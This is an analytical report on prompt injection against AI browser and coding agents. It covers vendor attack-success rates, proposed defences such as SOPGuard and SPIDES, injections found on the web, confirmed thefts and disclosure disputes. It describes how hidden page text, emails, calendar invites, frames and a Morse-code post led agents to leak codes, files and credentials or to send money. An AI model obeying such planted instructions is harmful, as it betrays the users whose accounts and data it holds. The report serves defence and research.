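In 2026 the trade site VentureBeat reported that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's browser agent about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged, a figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Professional testers had looked for prompt injections that worked on the previous model, Opus 4.7, in complex web environments. Anthropic then tried those attacks on Opus 4.8, ten times in each of 129 environments that it had kept out of the model's training. Of the injections the model saw, 31.5% succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

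Neither number exactly measures the risk a customer faces. The 31.5% is for the model without the safeguards that Anthropic adds by default in most of its agent products. These include probes, small detectors that look for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity. The 0.5% is probably too low, because the testers had aimed their attacks at Opus 4.7, and Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to the newer model. It is also the rate per attempt. With ten attempts in each environment, at least one attack succeeded in five of the 129 environments (3.9%).

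The table compares this result with others from the same card and from Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1. Each percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded when the model could reason before acting.

| Task and model | What the attacker was allowed | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 10 attempts in each of 129 environments, using attacks written for Opus 4.7 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
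| Browser, Fable 5.1 | 10 attempts in each of 110 environments, using attacks written for Opus 4.7 | 2.6% | 0% |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios the attacker had practised on | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Coding, Opus 5 | The same number of attempts and scenarios | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Coding, Opus 5, stronger attacker | The same, after longer practice with more varied attacks | 90.9% | 18.2% |
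| Controlling a computer by its screen, Opus 4.8 | 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 7.1% | 5.1% |

Safeguards helped most in the browser and least when the agent controlled a whole computer. In the whole-computer tests, an attacker with 200 attempts broke seven of the 14 scenarios without safeguards and eight with them. The attacker succeeded only once in 200 attempts at the additional scenario, so Anthropic considers this no real change.

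Neither card has a separate row for connectors, which let an agent use services such as email or a calendar. The closest evidence is a test of tool use by the security company Gray Swan. Its attacks on Fable 5.1 through tools succeeded 0.0% of the time within 15 attempts, even without filters specific to prompt injection. On an older Gray Swan test of tool use, which Anthropic now considers too easy, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 9.6% of the time within 100 attempts.

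### What happens when the attacker improves

In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test, even after 200 attempts and without safeguards. A developer waiting for a perfect score could have launched a coding agent then. But Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade, its automated attacker, because the existing version could no longer beat Anthropic's latest models. The stronger version succeeded on 7% of attempts against Opus 4.8. Its success rate fell to 2.7% against Opus 5, so Gray Swan trained Shade for longer, and the rate against the same model rose to 90.9%. Even with safeguards in place, the newest attacker succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

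The browser tests followed a similar course. Opus 4.8 had nearly reached zero on Anthropic's previous automated test before the professionals' attacks produced the 31.5%. Opus 5 then scored 0% across 129 browser scenarios, which prompted The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a very good result against those attacks, but weaker evidence about attacks nobody has written yet. Even for similar attacks, the sample is small. By a standard rule of thumb, seeing no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% of scenarios.

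Anthropic argues that the new coding attacker is far stronger than real criminals are likely to be. It practised on the exact test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent and risks detection with every try. This is a fair point about an attacker who emails strangers, but it's less convincing for a popular coding tool, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own copy.

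Still, Anthropic cut the success rate of attacks against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 10.8% to 1.9% with safeguards it added in the first three months of its Chrome pilot. A developer that launched in August would have exposed its first customers to many attacks that the November version stopped.

Waiting for the next model is less reliable. Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in several tests. When the models controlled a computer through its screen without safeguards, 7.1% of single hijacking attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.5% against Opus 4.7. In coding, with safeguards, the rate rose from 0.4% to 2.1%. Anthropic judged this an acceptable tradeoff for a model that less often mistook harmless text for an attack.

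A newer model can also fail to help if an older one answers some of its requests, as happened with Fable 5.1. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, it passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the strongest coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was meant to prevent one kind of misuse but had made prompt injection easier. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

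### How repeated attempts add up

The calculation behind the 99% argument works for any success rate p. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the 11.2% success rate Anthropic reported for its first Chrome pilot, an attacker has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At 0.5%, the attacker needs 200 attempts to have about a 63% chance.

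The lower rate is still worth having. An attacker needs about six attempts for an even chance of at least one success if each attempt works 11.2% of the time, and about 140 if the rate is 0.5%. Sending one person 140 malicious emails is much more likely to set off an alarm than sending six. But the attacker can instead send one email each to 140 people, so that no single inbox looks unusual.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. In the published results, 7% of attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding scenarios succeeded without safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly break every scenario, but they broke 23 of the 40. With safeguards, the formula predicts that about 98% of scenarios would be broken, but only 37.5% were.

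Attack success rates vary widely between situations, which the average doesn't show. A 10% success rate could mean that each attempt has a 10% chance of working on any target, or that attacks always work on one target in ten and never on the rest. The chance that at least one of ten attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is 65% in the first case and 10% in the second. Anthropic's coding results lie between these two cases.

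The formula also leaves out learning, which can help the defender as well as the attacker. A company might, for example, block an account after several suspicious messages. So the formula is a useful warning against treating 0.5% as zero, but a developer can't use it to predict how many customers will lose data.

When attacks succeed in only some test environments, a developer can use a delay to work out what those environments have in common. In Fable 5.1's browser test without safeguards, for example, all 29 successful attacks came from ten of the 110 environments. A developer that found such a pattern before launch could hold back the ability those environments relied on and release the rest of the product. However, it would find only the weaknesses its own testers had thought to test for.

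### Why the companies' rates can't be ranked

Anthropic's system cards include rival models, and on Gray Swan's newer test Anthropic's own models appear much harder to attack. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. For most of the others, the chance was between 24% and 53%.

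Gray Swan tested the models in this comparison under different conditions. It ran the Claude models without filters for prompt injection but with Anthropic's other filters on, and it tested rivals through their public services, which may add protection of their own. Gray Swan built the test from attacks submitted in public competitions, and models targeted in those competitions tend to do worse because contestants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic left those models out, which makes the comparison fairer but incomplete.

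Even the same model's score can change when the test changes. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The Fable 5.1 card lists 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the test and started counting answers from fallback models.

OpenAI's best-known figures come from GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, so a low attack success rate may mean a stronger model or a weaker attacker. VentureBeat found that other developers didn't break down their results by use, such as browsing or coding, as Anthropic did. A buyer choosing between two agentic browsers therefore has little basis for comparing their security.

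Outside researchers have measured much higher attack success rates in a finished product than the companies report. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Atlas handle private information on one page, such as an airline booking, and then visit a second page with hidden instructions to write that information there. Atlas was running GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained with help from an earlier version of GPT-Red. Hand-written attacks succeeded in 99 of 150 attempts (66%), counting only those in which Atlas copied the targeted data exactly. Most of the pages were imitations built by a language model, and the sample was small, with three attempts per combination of sites.

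The same researchers tested five published tools that scan web pages for injections. One missed at most 1% of the malicious pages but also flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. Another missed between 41% and 64% of the malicious pages. None of the five kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. Anthropic's probes may well be better, since they can use the model's internal state, but any filter has to trade one kind of error against the other.

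### What stops an attacker once the model fails

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study of seven agentic browsers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) assumed that some injections will work and asked whether anything else in the browser would then protect the user. In late January and early February 2026, they built simple websites on separate domains and tested by hand what each agent could read, whether it could type into a page, and whether it followed instructions it found there.

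Their main test used a frame, a panel in one web page that displays content from another site, as many adverts do. The same-origin policy stops each site from reading the other's content. The agents in Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet could read both and type into pages. A hijacked agent could therefore read private content from one site and enter it into a form on the other.

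The researchers carried out the whole theft on Atlas in agent mode. The outer page could steal from the frame, and the frame could steal from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying, because sensitive sites generally don't let other pages display them in frames, but many sites carry adverts from strangers.

The researchers also found the conditions for the attack on Chrome, Claude and Comet, but no injection that worked. They hadn't looked very hard, since sophisticated injections weren't their subject. In the basic test they asked each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas obeyed and the other three refused. The study therefore doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed against those three, but it does show that little besides the model's refusal was protecting the user's data on them.

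Some design choices made the security problems worse. Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside any page or frame, and both it and Atlas's agent could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Google had already published its plan to restrict Gemini to sites relevant to the task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner couldn't tell how Chrome determines relevance or whether a malicious page could influence the result.

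The safer products did less. Firefox's assistant received a page's main text only when the user clicked a button to summarise it, and couldn't type anything. Brave's ordinary assistant and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge couldn't read frames or act on pages either. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised users to be especially careful with Claude for Chrome.

### Isolation now, or a new rule later

The security company Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers, which it didn't name, and came to a similar diagnosis. The company's *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes stealing data from sites where the user was logged in, and secretly logging the user into an account the attacker controlled. The browsers' built-in restrictions were easy to get around. In one case the researchers got data out by putting it in the address of an approved site.

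Trail of Bits separates what developers can do quickly from what needs more research. The most effective quick measure is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser, much like Brave's separate profile. This blocks several kinds of attack at once, but it is as inconvenient as Brave's profile.

A developer could also replace one powerful tool with many narrow ones, such as a tool that works only with Gmail, but the agent would then struggle with any service nobody had built a tool for. The browser could also show users the exact text it is about to pass to the model, including anything invisible on the page, though Trail of Bits doubts that people would read long documents carefully. Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind on ordinary security updates for Chromium, the software they are built on. A developer can install those updates before launch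 without making the agent less useful.

For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every site whose content had entered the conversation. The agent could contact any site while the list was empty, and only the listed site once there was one. With two or more sites on the list, it could contact none, because the browser couldn't tell which site had influenced the agent.

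This rule is simple and doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Applied strictly, though, it would stop an agent from comparing laptops at two shops and saving the results in the user's notes. It also wouldn't stop a theft that stays on one site. Trail of Bits itself used a malicious Instagram message to make an agent collect the user's contacts, and noted that an agent able to type could send them back through Instagram's chat.

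### SOPGuard and SPIDES

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into an open-source agentic browser called BrowserOS, applies a less strict version of the same idea. It labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard works out which sources the agent used and adds their labels to the new text. Before the agent types that text into a page, the browser compares the labels with the page's address. If they don't match, it asks the user first.

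In the researchers' tests, SOPGuard reduced forbidden transfers between sites to zero. Without it, BrowserOS sometimes leaked data even when nobody was attacking. When it was asked to summarise a page containing a frame and write the summary on that page, it copied private content out of the frame every time. SOPGuard made tasks take 2% to 6% longer and had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agent completed.

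The finding of zero violations has two qualifications. First, SOPGuard relies on the same language model to work out where a piece of text came from, so an attacker can try to fool that step too. The researchers had little success when they tried this, but they accept that better attacks may exist. Second, a transfer the user approves doesn't count as a violation, and Claude Code users approved most of the requests they saw.

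*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a larger part of the problem. It argues that protecting the boundary between sites is insufficient, because a single shopping page can contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card. It proposes that the shop label each of these in the page's code. The agent then sees the shop's text but only placeholders for the review and the card. If it needs a summary of the review, it can pass the placeholder to a second model that has no tools, and the summary comes back as another placeholder.

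The agent may also ask to see the review itself. From then on, SPIDES treats the agent as possibly influenced by a stranger and asks the user before any click that could act on an account. The agent may send private data to a site only if the site is allowed to see it, the user approves, or nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. For example, a user who wants the agent to buy the headphones with the best reviews would have to approve the purchase.

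To make the test harsh, the researchers let the attacker choose a model's response whenever the model read the attacker's text, so training could offer no protection. SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks with each of five models. SOPGuard let through 53% to 73%, because it doesn't try to stop attacks within one site or harmful actions that don't move data between sites. The researchers chose the conditions for testing this rival system, but those omissions follow from SOPGuard's own definition of a violation.

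With SPIDES, the agents completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. For two of the five models, this was better than any other setup, including no defence. One reason is that providers' safety filters sometimes blocked models from reading attachments containing passwords, and SPIDES hid those attachments from the main model. The larger drawback was that users had to approve an average of 1.84 actions per completed task, compared with 0.22 with SOPGuard. The researchers also assumed an ideal user who could always tell a safe request from a dangerous one.

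SPIDES also relies on website owners to label their content correctly. On a site the user trusts, it treats unlabelled content as trustworthy and public, so a shop that forgets to label its reviews gives attackers a way in. The researchers compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for blind users. They tested SPIDES on 28 websites they had made themselves, and they had labelled the trusted ones correctly.

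A third approach puts the check in the service that the agent is using. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested notes on web pages that led an agent to give an outsider access to the user's account. Without a defence, the notes worked in all 73 attempts. When Hossen told one model that only the user's task could authorise access, seven of ten attacks still succeeded, though only one in ten did when the pages were worded differently. Hossen then had the service compare each request with what the user's task had authorised before the agent started. The agent was fooled as often as before, but the service rejected all 70 malicious requests and accepted all 73 legitimate ones. The tests used small websites on the researcher's own machine, and a real service would need a reliable way to learn what the user had asked for.

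### What a delay could deliver

A delay of weeks gives a developer enough time to add protections to its own software using known methods. The developer can install the latest browser updates, close reported attack routes, limit the agent's tools and run the agent in a separate profile, though these restrictions will still make the agent less useful after launch.

Judging by Anthropic's results between August and November 2025, a company can make its filters and training much better in a few months. It might also be able to build something like SOPGuard in that time. Five university researchers added a working version to an existing browser, so a large company could probably do the same, although it would need more time to reduce false alarms and test it against stronger attacks. A persistent attacker may still get through either kind of defense.

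No company can say when a model will reliably separate instructions from data. A browser maker also can't deliver the full version of SPIDES or Hossen's check by delaying its own product, because both depend on changes to other people's websites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also want browser makers to isolate agents by site and agree on common standards. They compare this to an earlier redesign in which browsers first ran each tab in its own process and later separated individual sites. The papers they cite for those two steps were published ten years apart.

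However, a developer that starts with a logged-out agent could add account access one service at a time instead of waiting ten years. It could begin with services that label their pages or check what an agent asks them to do.

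## How much harm early release has done, and who bears it

Adding account access one service at a time slows a product's rollout, which is worthwhile only if hijacked agents would otherwise do real damage. Advocates of waiting expect serious harm. Companies that have already released agents can reply that millions of people use them and very few have publicly reported a theft.

Lists of AI incidents don't establish how much harm early release has done, because they include experiments as well as thefts. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, for example, has an entry titled *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), which describes how a malicious calendar invitation could make Comet send out a user's local files and 1Password credentials. Researchers at Zenity Labs discovered this, and researchers were also behind the attacks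 on Atlas, Antigravity and Cowork described so far. Their work shows that an attack is possible, but the harm done depends on what criminals have tried and how often it has worked.

### What people have hidden on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for real prompt injections at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They compiled 3,963 typical injection phrases from earlier research and news reports, then looked for them in each page's text, its code and the technical headers that the server sends with it.

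The search produced 27,860 matches, but many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. After checking the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one, the researchers kept 12,075 on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387 injections on 2,042 websites. The table shows the aims of these injections. Those with more than one aim appear in several rows.

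| Aim of the hidden instruction | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make it reveal that it is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Make it promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract information from it | 13 | 10 |

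Most of the injections found in Common Crawl had little to do with stealing from users of agentic browsers. Website owners had written about 81% of them themselves, and the usual target was a bot that copies web pages in bulk. Of the 13 attempts to extract information, nine were aimed at the AI's own standing instructions and four at other secrets. Another 157 injections, listed in the table as disruption, contained commands such as "delete a database".

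Khodayari and colleagues analysed pages and tested the effect of these injections only in a laboratory, so they couldn't have seen one succeed against a real user. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Commercial models such as GPT did so 0.6% of the time, while small models reading plain text did so 8% of the time, probably because plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Some of the low rates make the models look safer than they are, since about a quarter of the runs that used a server's full response ended in an error. The test is also weak evidence of what would have happened to an agent's user, because a model that only writes summaries can't send an email or spend money.

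Google's security teams ran a similar search, in which Gemini sorted the matches and people checked the results. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports mostly pranks, attempts to improve a site's ranking and instructions for bots to go away. The few attempts at data theft were cruder than methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so the increase may be from a very small number. The security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

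Some prompt injection attempts are plainly criminal. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page advertising "military glasses". It contained 24 injections meant to persuade an AI that screens adverts to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real screening system.

Another security company, Zscaler, found a page disguised as documentation for a programming library. The page had instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested an agent on the page using 26 models, and the agent paid with four of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The article doesn't report any real victims, though a developer might well overlook a $3 charge.

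The attackers had also pushed this page up the search rankings so that agents would find it. Agents don't visit pages at random, so the figure of one page in 124,000 is a poor guide to an individual's risk. Common Crawl also leaves out most content behind a login, including email, private messages and calendars, which is where an agent with account access is most exposed. And the archive dates from the month OpenAI launched Atlas, when criminals had few browser agents to target. Their lack of interest then is weak evidence about the risk now that one extension has 12 million users.

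### Losses that people have confirmed

The clearest theft in the record took place in May 2026, when someone posted a message in Morse code to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok translated it. Giskard (2026), a company that sells AI testing, explains that Bankrbot, a second agent with access to a cryptocurrency wallet, treated the translation as a valid command. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000.

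Giskard reports that the thief eventually returned about 80% of the money, after being identified by other holders of the token. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a weaker source, says the recovery is disputed. It also describes a case where a sympathetic story persuaded an agent to give money away. The gift would have been small, but an ordinary numerical bug made the agent send about 52 million tokens, worth around $250,000 at the time. Prompt injection therefore explains, at most, why the agent sent any money, and not the size of the loss.

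The main confirmed case of harm among coding tools is Cline, where an attacker used a prompt injection flaw that a researcher had made public. The web surveys identify no user of an agentic browser who lost money or data.

ThreatCluster's *Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, gives a much larger figure of more than 90 organisations that fell victim to prompt injection in 2025. If that is right, the record of harm isn't nearly as thin as it looks. But the figure may combine attacks that hide instructions in text an AI agent reads with attacks in which a criminal who has already broken into a computer types malicious requests into its AI tools. Delaying an agentic browser until it resists hidden text would do nothing about the second kind. Without details of the cases, we can't tell how many of these organisations were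 harmed because a product launched early.

### Was the Binance theft a prompt injection?

The same distinction matters for the largest theft in which an AI tool played a part. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation North Korea denies.

The attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including one with a supposed chief executive, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a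 malicious script with stolen credentials and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, as Constantin reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026).

Neither Constantin's account of Binance's incident report nor the Reuters story *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (The Korea Times, 2026) mentions prompt injection. The hackers already controlled an employee's computer. The public account doesn't show whether they asked the tool for what they wanted, as that employee could have done, or planted text for it to read.

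Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the rest of the attack was conventional and that "none of it required a model" (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). In his view, the new element was that the victim's own AI had helped the attacker. His account supports limiting what an internal AI tool can access, but the $6.3 billion doesn't belong in a tally of losses from prompt injection.

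### How many victims could stay hidden

People will probably notice if their agent sends money to a stranger, but they may never find out if it copies a file. If a thief uses a stolen password three months later, the victim has little reason to connect it with a page that an agent once summarised. An agent's memory can further lengthen the delay between an attack and the harm it causes. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* lists a July 2026 study in which attacks that planted instructions in agents' memory files succeeded in later sessions as well as the current one.

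An investigation may not help much either. A hijacked agent uses the permissions its owner gave it, so a company's records show an authorised account doing something it was allowed to do. The best evidence would be the text the agent read just before it acted, but that is usually in logs held by the AI company or the customer, which outsiders can't search. A malicious website can also show its hidden instructions only to certain agents and serve a clean page to everyone else, including researchers' crawlers.

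Some victims also have reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a job interview can't report it without revealing that they were looking for another job. He had no information that this happened at Binance. People who gave an agent access to files against company policy would be in a similar position.

These gaps matter because hundreds or even thousands of thefts could occur without any becoming public. If each theft independently has a probability r of becoming public, the chance that all N thefts stay hidden is (1 − r)^N. If r is one in 100, there is about a 5% chance that none of 300 thefts becomes public. If r is one in 1,000, the same is true of about 3,000 thefts. For a product with 12 million users, that would be one victim in every 4,000 users.

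Unauthorised purchases, deleted files and strange emails to a boss are hard to miss, so a fairly high share of them should be reported. If they were common, many people would have complained by now. The lack of complaints therefore gives the companies that shipped early a reasonable case that their agents haven't caused widespread visible damage. Their case is much weaker for data copied without the user noticing, which is what the researchers' demonstrations mostly involve.

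### Asking the user

When a developer releases an agent that attackers can still fool, it usually relies on the user to catch attacks that the defences miss. OpenAI's Watch Mode requires the user to keep watching the tab, and most products require the user's approval before making a purchase or sending an email.

Brave decided against asking users to approve each site before its agent could act there. In its experience as a browser maker, repeated prompts that carry little information "train users to ignore warnings". Brave asks for approval only when its second model flags an action as risky, though it may change this policy after hearing from users and researchers. Per-site approval also wouldn't protect against a prompt injection in a stranger's message on a site the user trusts.

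Brave's explanation fits what is known about Claude Code, whose users approved about 93% of requests. That figure doesn't measure how well they supervised the agent, because almost all of the requests were presumably harmless. If an attacker is behind one of an agent's 1,000 requests, a user who approves them all unread will be right 999 times and will learn that reading them is a waste of effort. To measure supervision, a company would have to mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approve, much as employers test staff with fake scam emails. Anthropic's exercise with the pasted prompt came close to this, but it involved only one colleague.

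An agent that asks the user only about suspicious actions interrupts less often, but most of the remaining interruptions will still be false alarms. The monitor on OpenAI's Operator stopped the agent on about one harmless screen in 300. If one page in 124,000 contained an injection, as in Khodayari and colleagues' sample, such a monitor would raise more than 400 false alarms for every real attack, and users would get used to clicking past the warnings.

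Researchers are looking for ways to involve people less often. In a 2026 study on the University of Washington lab's list, they identified what influences people's decisions to give agents access to data, then trained a model to predict those decisions. The model could spare users many prompts, but it could also reproduce their mistakes if it learns from people who approve too much. A later project from the lab compares six designs for an assistant that helps users manage permissions, so the best way to ask is still an open question.

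### What a delay costs, and whom it protects

There is even less evidence about the benefits of these agents than about the harm. Brave expects AI browsing to help people research a topic across several websites, compare products, check discount codes and summarise the news, but it offers no measurements. An agent can do nearly all of that without logging into anything, so customers who use it for those tasks would lose very little if a developer held back only account access.

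But if an agent with account access saved each of 500,000 users an hour a month, delaying its release by a month would lose them 500,000 hours. In the earlier example, where one user in 10,000 met an attack each month, about 0.7 attacks a month succeeded against that many users. To justify the delay, each theft would have to do more than 700,000 hours' worth of damage on average. Even if one user in 100 met an attack, each theft would have to do about 7,000 hours' worth, or more than three years of full-time work.

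On these assumptions, ordinary customers gain more from early release than they lose, by a fairly wide margin. The result would change if agents saved only a few minutes a month, which is possible when the user has to watch them work. It would also change if attacks became far more common, or if a single message worked on thousands of users at once. Nobody outside the companies has good figures for any of these.

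The totals also don't separate harm to users from harm to other people. The user who saves an hour chose to install the agent, but the people named in the user's files did not. If Cowork had asked for confirmation in PromptArmor's demonstration, it would have asked the person using Claude, not anyone else named in the stolen loan estimate. In the Grok theft, the sale of the stolen tokens briefly disrupted the price for everyone else who held them.

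A business can sometimes absorb its customers' losses. Binance promised to repay them in full, and had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. Lee Kwang-wook, a South Korean lawyer, argues in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026) that a company using an AI assistant keeps its own legal duty to protect personal data, even when a famous technology firm supplied the assistant. He writes that a contract making the supplier responsible can't replace that duty, so the company should limit what the assistant can read and where it can send things before using it.

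## How public disclosure affects fixes and launches

Much of what companies know about how attackers might hijack their AI assistants comes from researchers who publish flaws, and companies need this knowledge to limit what the assistants read and send. With ordinary software, a researcher's plan to publish also pushes the vendor to finish a fix before the details come out. This pressure is weaker for prompt injection, because the vendor often has no complete fix and may not accept that the report describes a flaw.

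### Brave's reports on Comet

While developing its own browser agent in 2025, Brave examined rival products, including Perplexity's Comet. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating that text from the user's request. In their demonstration, the user only clicked a button to summarize a Reddit page. A hidden comment on the page made Comet look up the user's email address, request a login code from Perplexity and read the code in the user's Gmail. Comet then posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment, which let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account.

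Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity produced a first fix within two days, but a day later Brave found that it was incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. Brave's test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed, and it published on 20 August. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. Perplexity later told CNET that it had patched the flaw, according to SQ Magazine, a weak source that gets the date of Brave's first report wrong.

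For about a week, a vendor trying to fix the flaw and a researcher checking its work both thought they had finished. Repeating the attack is a good way to test a patch for an ordinary bug, but with prompt injection, a failed attack may only mean that the model resisted that particular wording.

The notice of publication may have prompted Perplexity to act faster, since the improved fix was in place two days later. But Brave's timeline lists no tests between 28 July and 13 August, so Perplexity could have improved the fix before receiving the notice.

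Brave found another flaw on 1 October, according to PPC Land. When a user took a screenshot of a page and asked Comet about it, Comet could pick up instructions that the user couldn't see. Perplexity made Comet free for everyone the next day. Brave published this second set of findings on 21 October, the day OpenAI launched Atlas. Willison wrote that evening that he couldn't tell from Brave's post whether the vendors had fixed either of the two bugs it described. In a separate attack called CometJacking, a malicious link carries commands for the assistant. Perplexity reportedly saw "no security impact" in reports of this attack and marked them "not applicable".

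Brave competes with Perplexity and OpenAI, and it promoted its own forthcoming agent in the same post that disclosed the flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser. That gave it a reason to examine rivals' products and to publish when people were paying attention. The flaw was still real, since Perplexity acknowledged Brave's first report and tried to fix the problem.

### Vendors that decline to coordinate

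Trail of Bits didn't name the browsers it attacked, explaining that the affected vendors had declined coordinated disclosure and that the weaknesses were common to agentic browsers in general. It did publish examples of the text it had used, which attackers can try on every browser. Without the names, customers can't tell which browsers to avoid. Leaving them out also favours vendors that refuse to cooperate.

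The University of Washington researchers gave vendors more than 60 days' notice before naming the seven browsers they studied. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. OpenAI's objection had some merit, because in the researchers' test the user asked Atlas to follow the page's instructions. A company that receives many speculative reports also needs a way to sort them.

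However, the study examined what protects users after an injection succeeds, and OpenAI expects some injections to succeed. Under OpenAI's rule, a researcher who finds that containment is missing must also get an injection past the model before the company will look at the report.

The researchers' accounts differ on which vendors replied. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's project page, last updated on 15 April 2026, lists Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that didn't answer. The paper lists only OpenAI as declining, and lists Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied. In a later article, the University of Washington added that Perplexity had declined. Firefox therefore probably never answered, and the project page probably lists it among the vendors that declined by mistake, in place of Perplexity.

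Of the four companies whose agents could get around the same-origin policy, only Google engaged with the findings. Brave and Microsoft, which were not among the four, also replied helpfully, though Microsoft had helped fund the research.

Researchers can sometimes publish a defence as well as a flaw. Wang and colleagues released the code for SOPGuard together with their test data, so a browser maker can check its own product and try the defence without corresponding with the researchers.

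### Two reports on one extension, a day apart

At the end of 2025, Anthropic received two reports about its Chrome extension through HackerOne, a service that handles bug reports for companies. The first was about the flaw that let any website give Claude instructions, and was made on 26 December, according to Koi's own timeline. Anthropic confirmed the flaw the next day and released a fix on 15 January, 20 days after the report. It closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because another company's faulty component still put people with older versions at risk.

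The second report came on 27 December from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how a malicious email could make Claude run an attacker's code when the user asked for a summary of recent messages. On 12 January Zenity submitted a further report showing that an attacker could use this to steal whole accounts, and HackerOne closed it as a duplicate. On 27 January Anthropic closed the original report as "Informative" and ruled the later one ineligible for its disclosure programme.

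Zenity published its findings in August 2026 and wrote that the risks remained. In its demonstrations, an attacker needed only one email to copy the user's inbox and take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude. The attack could also share every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker, but only if the user first approved a plan that looked reasonable.

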